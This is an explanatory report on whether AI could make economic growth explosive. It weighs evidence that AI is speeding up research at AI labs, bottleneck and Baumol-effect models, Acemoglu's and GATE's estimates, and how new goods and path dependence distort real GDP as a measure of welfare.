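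The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made scores rise about 1.7 times as fast as before.

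The result is sensitive to METR's choices. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the judgment.

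Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. A Russian article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the numbers. AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need human involvement. The company's capability index, built from 92 tests, has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, up from 0.091 before. This 1.3-fold increase in pace is not statistically significant. DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Argon model to more investment and computing power.

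At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in improving its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). This appears to contradict the October report only partly, because a statistically insignificant rise of 30% is compatible with a real speed-up of that size, and Google has released several more models in recent months. But news accounts of the interview don't include a measurement that separates AI's contribution from that of Google's growing spending on computers, so the older October figures are better evidence for a projection.

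Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more cautious in October, saying the company was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Gladstone AI reported the same month that most of the researchers it interviewed expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, to emerge within 3 to 12 months.

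The speed-up so far is real at one company and uncertain at the other two, and it does not yet show that the loops exceed the threshold. Even a doubling of research speed fits a semi-endogenous model in which growth later settles down again, as it would after a doubling of the number of researchers. In an explosive loop, by contrast, the speed-up would keep increasing because the models get better, even after allowing for extra staff and computing power. METR found that AI's contribution at Anthropic was growing over time, as it would early in such a loop, but one year of data from one company is little to extrapolate from.

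### Why faster coding is not equally fast progress

The measures of activity at these companies have risen far more than the measures of progress:

| Company | Use of AI in research | Improvement in models, relative to a comparison trend |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents work 11 times as long per researcher | 1.2 times as fast |
| Anthropic | Staff using the best internal model report being about 12 times as productive | 1.9 times as fast, or 1.4 with other companies' models included |
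| Google DeepMind | AI writes more than 75% of production code | 1.3 times as fast, not statistically significant |

People building projections often use a figure from the middle column as the increase in research speed. METR considered Anthropic's survey answers very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. OpenAI makes a similar point in its September report, noting that the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' effort and that computing power limits how many experiments they can run.

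Ordinary software companies have the same problem. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers with AI tools wrote 30% more code, but the rise in completed software was not statistically significant, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The extra code had to wait for people to review it, and the average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5.

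A short calculation shows how much of a speed-up can disappear. If coding is a fraction c of research work and AI makes it x times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/x)

With c at 30% and coding ten times as fast (x = 10), this is 1.37. Instant coding would raise it only to 1.43. The idea production function then reduces the effect further. If research became 1.37 times as productive and stayed there, with people still limiting the pace of research, technology would eventually be about 11% above its old path (1.37 to the power 0.32), but its long-run growth rate would be unchanged.

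A count of research papers can mislead in the same way. When ideas get harder to find, each improvement takes more research, so the number of papers can multiply while technology advances at its usual pace. It is better to base a projection on how fast the technology improves, after allowing for growth in staff and computing power. For AI research in late 2026, the published estimates support a current speed-up of between none and about threefold. The best-documented case is a doubling at Anthropic. The projection should include full automation of software research as a separate assumption with its own date.

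## Checking what could hold growth back

If AI did all software research, people would still build houses, nurse patients and run courts. Whether that work would slow the whole economy depends on how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one input falls 1% relative to another, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. Spending then shifts toward the input that became cheaper if σ is above 1 (the inputs are "gross substitutes"), and toward the other if σ is below 1 ("gross complements").

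### A two-task economy

Suppose an economy has only two tasks, calculation and care. With X units of calculation and C units of care, its output is

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/C)

This formula has a σ of 0.5. At the start X and C are both 1, output is 1, and people spend half their money on each task. Computers then multiply the amount of calculation while care stays at 1:

| Calculation | Output | Share of spending on calculation |
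|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Output can never pass 2. In the fourth row, a unit of calculation costs one ten-thousandth as much as a unit of care. Doubling calculation again would raise output by only 0.5%, while doubling care would nearly double it. This is called a Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who explained why live music and teaching keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

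The table doesn't account for workers changing jobs. If half the workers did the calculating at first, they could move into care once computers replaced them. That would double the amount of care and raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.

More generally, let s be the share of spending that goes to tasks machines can suddenly do without limit. If everyone else stays where they are, output can rise by a factor of at most

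(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If the displaced workers and their equipment spread over the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). Two values of σ matter below, 0.3 and 0.61, because economists have built well-known AI projections on them:

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers stay | σ = 0.61, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
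| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 100 times | 2,000 times |

Binder's 20-fold limit, for an economy in which people must still do one task in 20, applies when workers move into the remaining tasks and σ is zero. All of these limits are on the level of output, not on how fast the economy reaches it.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, automation spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. Bottlenecks may limit growth, but growth can still explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu later showed how automation could continue for decades without changing the growth rate or capital's share of income. Better machines lower capital's share by making their work cheaper, and automating more tasks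 raises it again.

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks in such an economy weak links, because the scarcest one limits output. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. But most of the productivity growth in American business since 1950 came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had automated no further tasks after that year, at least 87% of the growth would have been lost, even with machines improving as they did. One input is shaky because it came from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. If ChatGPT's automation rates were double the true rates, the minimum advantage of machines in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

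Their ceilings on GDP gains look low. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Cognitive work is a third of GDP, and an unlimited free supply would raise GDP by less than 20%. But these figures assume that nothing else changes. If the displaced office workers moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the workforce there, GDP would rise by about 48% under the same production function, and by more once investment caught up.

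Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production. They vary how fast machines improve:

- If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, firms at first automate about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, the rate is about 4% a year. Growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep some essential tasks.

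In the first case, keeping 3% of tasks human forever makes no visible difference for 75 years, because so many other tasks have yet to be automated. In the second case, the simple formula T = 1/((r − 1) · g) would put the singularity 23 years after the simulation's start in 2020, but weak links delay it to about 40 years after the start.

Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up a lot only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps. Conversable Economist states the practical conclusion in the title of *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

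The best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. Chips hold 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected with complements. It is less clear whether AI will follow the same path. Cheaper computing lowers that share when computers keep doing the same tasks, but AI is useful mainly because it takes over new ones.

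Several critics accept the arithmetic but dispute the pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in this model improve all tasks alike, whereas inventors would aim at the bottleneck. The two-task economy supports this, since once calculation has grown a hundredfold, a 1% improvement in care is worth about 100 times as much as a 1% improvement in calculation. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, and separating AI research from other research so that AI can improve itself. Adding digital workers would change the model less than it seems, because machines in it can already replace people completely at any task they do cheaply enough. The effect would depend on how soon digital workers could do the remaining tasks.

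In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones allows. The post gives 13% as the Jones paper's fastest case for 2040, compared with just under 10% in the March version, so the projection varies even between its authors' own versions.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

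Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, reaches a much smaller number without needing weak links. His *The simple macroeconomics of AI* relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving on some tasks raises the whole economy's productivity by

share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu begins with an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, measured by value. Using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI assistants saved about 27% of labor costs, or roughly 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over the decade, less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. In June 2026 he still expected about 0.55%, according to *Nobel Laureate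 Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The theorem can also give larger estimates under different assumptions. If AI affected 30% of tasks and saved 40% of their cost, the gain would be 12% over the decade, or 1.1% a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that Anthropic based on how people use its Claude models. Both use the same accounting framework, but Anthropic's range is 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

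AI progress has overtaken the estimate's inputs on what AI can do. They describe assistants of about 2023 that helped people with short pieces of writing or customer service, whereas OpenAI's agents now finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The economic results have lagged behind. In company surveys that Nicholas Bloom presented in February 2026, summarized by the Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), 78% of firms used AI, but 91% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, respondents thought AI had added 0.24% to sales over those years, or 0.08% a year, which is remarkably close to Acemoglu's pace. They expected 2.25% over the next three years, about nine times as much. (Sales are only a rough guide to productivity.)

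So his figure describes the recent past fairly well and is probably too low for the next decade. It is no guide to full automation, because the formula includes only savings on work that the economy already does. It leaves out a digital workforce that grows every year, faster research and new products. Even a result ten times as large would be ordinary by historical standards. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would leave GDP per person 7% higher after a decade. Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the boom of 1995–2004.

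### GATE and the case for a long burst

Even if a ceiling on output eventually ends an acceleration, output can grow enormously first. If machines do 95% of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, and workers can move freely between them, output can rise 72-fold before reaching the ceiling. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 16 years.

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out such a path. It links computing power to output in a loop:

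1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. Together these determine the supply of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. The more effective compute goes into training the largest AI system, the larger the fraction of tasks AI can do.
3. The rest runs that system. Dividing it by the computing power needed to match one person gives the number of digital workers on each task.
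4. People and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital, whose exponent is 0.35. The tasks are gross complements, with σ at 0.61.
5. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and further investment so as to make people as well off as possible over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. They had expected Baumol effects to hold growth back more.

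The ceilings above help explain the result. With 30% of tasks automated and workers free to move, the economy's effective labor can rise 2.5-fold. Output can rise 1.8-fold with the existing capital stock and 2.5-fold once capital catches up, which is enough for five years of growth at 20% a year. Meanwhile, AI learns more tasks and raises the ceiling, so no one ceiling limits growth in the model for long.

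Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt whether AI will get past 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three in place, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Much lower values of σ usually don't prevent a large acceleration either.

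The default σ still has a problem, because it comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labor in the US economy. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks, because the estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. A model that uses such an estimate and also automates tasks separately counts this response twice, which makes bottlenecks look too weak. Lowering σ to 0.3 would cut the ceiling from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold.

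The larger disagreement is about how fast tasks could be automated. At the rates Jones and Tonetti start from, automating half of the remaining human tasks would take 17 to 40 years. In GATE, enough spending on computers can do it in a few years. The model's planner chooses the ideal investment in AI, which came out at $25 trillion for 2025, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

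Skeptics criticize GATE for what it omits. It does not treat robots separately, although AI has made slower progress with physical work, and it does not model the slow spread of technology from firm to firm. It also ignores shortages of training data and the market power of AI companies, and it leaves out land and natural resources unless the user adds them. Some AI researchers think GATE is far too cautious, because in the model AI improves only chips and software and no other technology. Software also cannot improve itself explosively in the model unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates. Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. For someone building a projection, GATE is useful for showing that growth could become very fast well before full automation, but its dates deserve little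 weight.

### Delays and lasting limits

A projection has to treat obstacles that delay growth differently from those that limit how far it can go. A delay moves the growth path to a later date, while a lasting limit changes the path. For example, if growth would otherwise be 30% a year, a five-year delay leaves output 73% lower at any given date afterwards, but the growth rate can still be 30%.

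| Obstacle | What is scarce | What would relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Legal permission to use machines | New laws, or competition from places that allow it |
| Adoption | Managers' time and reorganized workplaces | Experience, and new firms built around AI |
| Building time | Factories, power plants and chip plants | Investment and faster construction |
| Land | Space in places people want to be | Denser building, better transport |
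| Natural resources | Energy and minerals within reach | Other materials, recycling, more efficient use |
| Governance | Human judgment and consent | Only a decision to delegate |
| Personal services | The time of human beings | Nothing, if the buyer wants a person |

The first three are usually temporary. Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the waits for code review that slow software companies today can shorten once a company reorganizes the work. Building quickly is possible but expensive. In GATE's default settings, expanding the capital stock by 10% in a year adds 5% to the cost of the new capital, and doubling it in a year adds 50%. Regulation is the hardest to classify because one rule might delay a power line by three years, while a law requiring every judge to be human could last as long as people want it to.

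How much land limits growth depends on σ. Trammell and Korinek calculate that growth still reaches 20% when land and other resources earn 5% of income, but they assume that σ is 1, so that share never rises. If land and other resources were gross complements to everything else and their productivity never improved, the 95% row of the table would apply, in the columns where workers stay put, since nobody can move more land into use. The ceiling would be 3.6 times today's output with σ at 0.3 and 100 times with σ at 0.61. I am wary of the lower number, and of any ceiling that treats an acre as a fixed amount of production, because farmers have multiplied what they get from each acre.

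Governance can also limit growth. Voters, judges and company boards can consider only so many decisions a year, and machines can take over those decisions only if people agree to let them. But a single approval can cover a small workshop or a thousand factories, so the limit matters less where general rules are enough than where each case needs its own hearing.

Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sports. These do not all belong together. Rewiring needs a person only until robots are skillful enough, but a football match between robots is a different product. Where buyers want a human being, the number of people sets the supply, which also makes such services a possible source of wages. If they are gross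 complements to other goods, they will take up a growing share of spending and pull measured growth down toward their own slow pace. People could still have vastly more of everything else by then. (New goods can also make measured growth slow, for separate reasons.)

### Naming the scarce input

Every economy has bottlenecks, so knowing that they will exist is almost no help in predicting growth. People often make the mistake of stopping there, without identifying the scarce input or saying how poorly other things can replace it. In the table of ceilings, the economies with 95% automation all have a bottleneck, but their output can rise anywhere from 3.6-fold to 2,000-fold.

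A usable claim that an input will hold back growth must give the input's current share of spending, its elasticity of substitution (σ) with everything else, and how fast its supply can grow. Supply growth is easy to forget. If generation doubled every four years, Binder's initial doubling time, the supply of electricity would grow by 19% a year. Even if nothing could replace electricity and the economy could not use it more efficiently, this bottleneck would still let the economy grow six times as fast as today's. If the scarce input were human caregivers' time, again with no substitutes, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which their number and skill increased, perhaps 1% a year.

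## Accounting for new goods and services

Real GDP might not grow explosively even if nothing held back the production of today's goods. An economy with transformative AI would probably also make many things that nobody can buy today, and people would spend part of their money on them. If output of these new goods and services grew slowly, it would pull down real GDP growth, which is an average across everything people buy, even though the new products would make people better off.

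### Why variety matters

Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) opens with his case, according to Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. He could afford any number of horses and carriages, but the sixteenth carriage added very little to his life, and he could not buy a drug that nobody had invented yet.

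In a talk called *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would correctly observe that well-being levels off as people get more horses, but they could not tell from their data how much a telephone might add.

AI could widen the range of goods because it would do the work of researchers and designers as well as factory workers. If machines did what people would have done anyway, but 100 times faster, a thousand years of new products could arrive in ten.

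New goods may also lead people to save more, which would speed up growth in the robot economy. In the standard model of saving, extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but a dollar may be worth more in a future with better things to buy. Trammell makes this argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) and concludes that models without new products understate the benefits of growth.

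### When real GDP tracks welfare

As a formula, the spending-weighted average behind real GDP growth is

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and wᵢ is its current share of spending. Statisticians update the shares continually and link the growth rates into a series, a method called chain-weighting.

This series tracks welfare only if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that budget shares don't change with income. When people choose freely at market prices, a good's share of spending measures how much they value 1% more of it. If the shares depend only on relative prices, these small gains add up consistently, so higher real GDP always means that people are better off, and the order in which the quantities of different goods grow doesn't matter.

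Neither part of the condition holds in practice. People's tastes differ, and a starving person spends a far larger share of their money on basic food than Elon Musk does. Real GDP can therefore depend on the path an economy took as well as where it ended up, a problem known as path dependence.

Suppose, in a simplified version of an example from Trammell, that food output grows by 5% a year for 20 years. In one scenario, food is the only good, so real GDP rises to 2.65 times its starting level. In another, somebody invents the string quartet at the start, and people spend half their money on concerts. The number of concerts grows by 1% a year, so real GDP grows by 3% a year and reaches 1.81 times its starting level. The musicians then retire and nobody replaces them. People in both scenarios now have the same amount of food and nothing else, but real GDP is at least 32% lower in the second.

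Real GDP is a good guide to which of two countries is richer today, or whether a country is in recession, and over the centuries it has risen along with living standards. But a projection compares possible futures with different technologies, and Trammell argues that the usual correlations are of little help there. He imagines a list of potential goods in which each new one grows more slowly than the one before. If people invent only the first, GDP grows by 5% a year, but if they invent the first ten, it eventually grows by 0.5%. The second future is better, yet in either one, countries with higher GDP would be more prosperous and GDP would fall in bad years, so nobody would notice anything wrong with the statistic.

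### An old good that doubles and redoubles

How far can GDP and output come apart after full automation? Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example with two goods. People's well-being is

U = ln(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the old good and the new one. Each doubling of the old good halves the value of another unit, while another unit of the new good is always worth the same. The growth rates are continuous.

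1. At first only the old good exists. Its output grows by 2% a year, and so does GDP.
2. When x₁ reaches 1, a breakthrough automates all production and makes the new good possible. Productivity then grows by 30% a year for both goods. People want no more of the old good at the going price, so all the extra output consists of the new one. After 14 years they have 1 unit of the old good and about 66 of the new, and GDP has been growing by 30% a year.
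3. From then on, productivity in the old good grows by 100% a year, while productivity in the new good stops growing. The old good's price falls as fast as its quantity rises, so it keeps 1/67 of spending.

GDP growth is now

1/67 × 100% + 66/67 × 0% = 1.5%

Ten years later the economy makes 22,000 times as much of the old good, but real GDP is only 16% higher. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, but people would need another 62 years of such growth to become as well off as people with the new good were in year 14.

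The 1.5% is consistent with what people want in this example. They value the 22,000-fold increase in the old good about as much as ten more units of the new one, which would be a rise of 15%. Real GDP is misleading for comparing the two futures, because it grows much faster in the worse one.

The result also depends on the numbers Trammell chose. Productivity in the new good has to stop growing just as productivity in the old one starts to grow rapidly. And if output of the old good grew superexponentially, so would GDP, at 1/67 of the rate. For GDP growth to fall toward zero even then, the well-being people can get from the old good must have a limit. Trammell thinks this is probably true of everything on sale today.

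### An endless series of goods

A single good whose production grows slowly holds back growth only until its production speeds up too. In a second model, Trammell assumes that every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, and that new goods keep appearing indefinitely. He compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

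Each good in the model can add only a limited amount to well-being, however much of it people have. Its cost falls steadily to zero on a fixed date. With the budget Trammell gives them, people start buying a good one year before that date. When i years remain, they buy −ln(i) units, which rises without limit as i approaches zero.

To see how this affects GDP, divide the goods people are buying into 100 equal batches according to when they will become free. These are four of them:

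| Time until the good is free | Batch's share of spending | Growth in quantity, per year | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 0.38% | 1,055% | 4 points |
| 0.5 years | 1.39% | 289% | 4 points |
| 0.1 years | 0.92% | 434% | 4 points |
| 0.02 years | 0.31% | 1,278% | 4 points |

Every batch contributes 4 percentage points to GDP growth, so growth stays at 400% a year. The output of each good explodes, but by then people spend almost nothing on it.

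The 400% figure is arbitrary because it depends on how long goods take to become free. If they took a century instead of a year, GDP would grow by 4% a year. If they went through the same stages ten times as fast, GDP growth would be ten times as high. In the model, GDP growth can stay constant while the output of every good explodes, but this is no reason to expect slow growth if AI speeds up the whole sequence.

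Trammell finds this argument for explosive growth powerful but has two reservations. Some technologies may have to develop in steps that adding workers cannot speed up. Machines might also change which products people develop, as well as speeding up their development.

Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, reaches a similar result without any good becoming unlimited. A constant number of new goods each year is enough for steady GDP growth if each good gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages and people spend only a limited share on very old goods. The quantity and quality of each good don't have to grow exponentially. Horii also argues that measured growth tends to understate the gains. He asks whether readers would move back 200 years with any budget they liked. For anyone who would refuse, no income could make up for the missing goods.

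These models offer a different explanation for the steady growth of rich countries from semi-endogenous models, in which population growth sets the pace. Trammell guesses that new goods help explain this steady growth. He suggests that the world economy grew mainly by supporting more people at the same standard of living before birth rates fell, and by giving each person new kinds of things afterwards. James Bessen has documented that spending on a type of product tends to rise as the product becomes abundant and later to fall. That pattern is consistent with Trammell's explanation, but it does not show how much of past growth came from new goods.

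### Goods that are free or too cheap

Economists have long worried about another problem, which is that GDP misses the benefit buyers get when a new product first appears at a price well below what they would have paid. This benefit, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay, is called consumer surplus. It can be especially large for free software. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025, compared with an estimated 400 million weekly users. They also point out that AI services often improve without a change in price, which makes the improvement hard for statisticians to record.

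Errors of this kind can be large. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes how two MIT researchers used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogs and adjust prices for better quality. They found that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, or about 4.2% a year, compared with 10.3-fold, or about 2.6% a year, in the existing figures.

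Better data can in principle fix such errors, but even perfect data would leave measured growth in the two-good example at 1.5%. There, the new good enters the market at the price at which people first become willing to buy it, so no benefit goes unmeasured.

### Is it just the Baumol effect?

The two-good example resembles the Baumol effect, in which slow-growing goods take up a growing share of spending. Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's post, argued that the two are the same. In Riedel's version, the new good has always been available, with slow productivity growth, but people buy none of it until they have plenty of the old good. Then their spending shifts, and GDP growth falls toward the slow good's rate. This result comes from what people want and requires no invention or automation. Riedel concluded that past growth is still a reasonable guide to growth with AI, and that studying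 people's wants would reduce the uncertainty more than studying future technology.

Trammell was happy to call it "basically Baumol", but he defended the distinction on two grounds. First, people who invoke Baumol effects against explosive growth usually have in mind work that only humans can do, and it is hard to find such work that is important enough to hold back the whole economy. His example doesn't need any, because machines make everything. Second, in Riedel's version, it would be a coincidence if spending shifted to slow goods just as AI arrived, but the two would naturally happen together if the same advances that automate production also make new goods possible.

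Riedel replied that automation normally means producing more of what people could already make. The only product Riedel could think of that would be impossible without automation was a far-fetched one, human paintings of a fully automated economy. Trammell then retitled his post to make clear that the new goods were an additional assumption.

Riedel is right about the mathematics, and Trammell agrees. They still disagree about how different the products of an automated economy would be from those that people were going to make anyway. Trammell's argument has some force, because an economy growing by 30% a year is soon hundreds of times larger, and nobody has seen what people buy at that level of income. But he was only trying to show that the effect is possible, and he said he would be surprised if it alone outweighed the direct boost from automation.

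### Why new goods might grow slowly

New goods slow GDP growth only if their output grows more slowly than average, and the output of many new goods grows faster. Semiconductor output, for example, has grown faster than the output of musical performances, which are much older. Trammell gives two reasons to think that a wider range of goods could still slow growth.

First, adding products spreads research more thinly. Suppose a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by 5% a year when they all work on one product. If they are split evenly across ten products, and research on one doesn't help the others, each improves by 0.5% a year. AI would supply more researchers, but if the number of products grew just as fast, each product would get the same amount of research as before.

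Some economists explain past growth with what Trammell calls second-wave endogenous growth models. In these models, a larger population develops more products instead of improving each one faster, so the growth rate does not keep rising with the number of researchers. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, he explains a serious flaw in almost all of them. They imply that a country could produce infinite real GDP in almost no time by quickly cutting the number of products and concentrating its researchers on the rest. This is implausible because somebody would presumably have tried it if it worked.

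Only the earliest of these models, from 1998, avoids the problem, by assuming that extra researchers working on the same product soon get in one another's way. Even in that model, full automation would make growth accelerate without limit, though perhaps slowly, because the growth rate of the robot population would keep rising. So the models built on thinly spread research give little support to the idea that variety would stop an acceleration. Trammell thinks the long slowdown in progress per researcher happened mainly because ideas get harder to find.

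His second reason is that producers often learn by making things. While a new good is expensive, they make little of it, so they learn slowly and may find it harder to increase output than they would for an established product. General-purpose robots might weaken this effect, since they could use skills learned on one product to make the next.

A projection can allow for new goods by giving them a share of spending and a growth rate of their own. If the output of existing goods grows by 30% a year, real GDP growth is:

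| Share of spending on new goods | New goods grow 5% a year | New goods grow 30% a year | New goods grow 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 30% | 65% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 86% |

GDP growth falls to familiar rates only if new goods have a large share and grow slowly. There is no good evidence yet for choosing one column over another, so a projection should show more than one.

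### Even odds of explosive GDP growth

In August 2026 Trammell estimated the highest growth rate that real GDP will ever reach, counting only rates that last long enough for GDP to grow about tenfold. He sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently limit GDP growth to at most ten times today's rate. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, aspects of governance and the human touch.

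Otherwise, he expects full automation, or something close enough to it. In that case his central guess is a growth rate one million to ten million times today's, based on how fast an octopus can multiply. But he is very unsure, and gives a one-in-four chance that growth still peaks at less than ten times today's rate, because of new goods or because regulation and slow adoption delay it for decades. Altogether the chance of a peak below ten times is

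1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

This gives a 50% chance that measured growth ever becomes explosive. The inputs are personal judgments, and Trammell says he is better at having insights than at weighing them. The calculation is most useful for showing where the doubt comes from. Two thirds of the chance of slower growth comes from things in fixed supply. Slow growth after full automation accounts for only one sixth of the total probability, and new goods are one possible cause of it.

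Some of the goods in fixed supply in the first group hold GDP back only because people like to buy them. If a government banned renting beaches and selling artifacts, people would spend the money on things that robots can make more of. GDP growth could then become explosive, although people would lose something they value.

### What to measure instead

The best replacement for real GDP depends on what a forecaster wants to know.

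GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) adds the value of free and new goods to GDP. It estimates that value mainly through experiments in which people choose between a product and money. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, made the choices real, so participants could lose access to Facebook and be paid for it. They found that counting Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in US welfare. Advertising revenue, which GDP already includes, is a poor substitute for this estimate because advertisers pay for views regardless of how much viewers value the content.

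The same method gives a value for AI chatbots. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user. In March 2026 this was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

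Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was only about $14 billion in 2025, so users appear to get most of the benefit. The figures are rough because nobody in the surveys actually had to give up their chatbot. Half of the users said they would do so for about $11, while 12% refused even $500, so a minority accounts for most of the value. The effect on growth is modest so far. The $67 billion increase in one year is about 0.3% of US GDP in 2019, and a smaller share of today's GDP.

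GDP-B is the right tool for measuring the value of a particular free product. It does not remove path dependence, because a figure that adds missing benefits to real GDP still rests on the same assumptions about preferences.

**The value of a statistical life.** Trammell and Jones try to avoid those assumptions. Their method starts from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more person in 10,000 each year, the value of a statistical life is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million. In theory, this equals the well-being people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the well-being they get from one more dollar. It therefore covers everything that makes life worth living, including new goods, clean air and political freedom.

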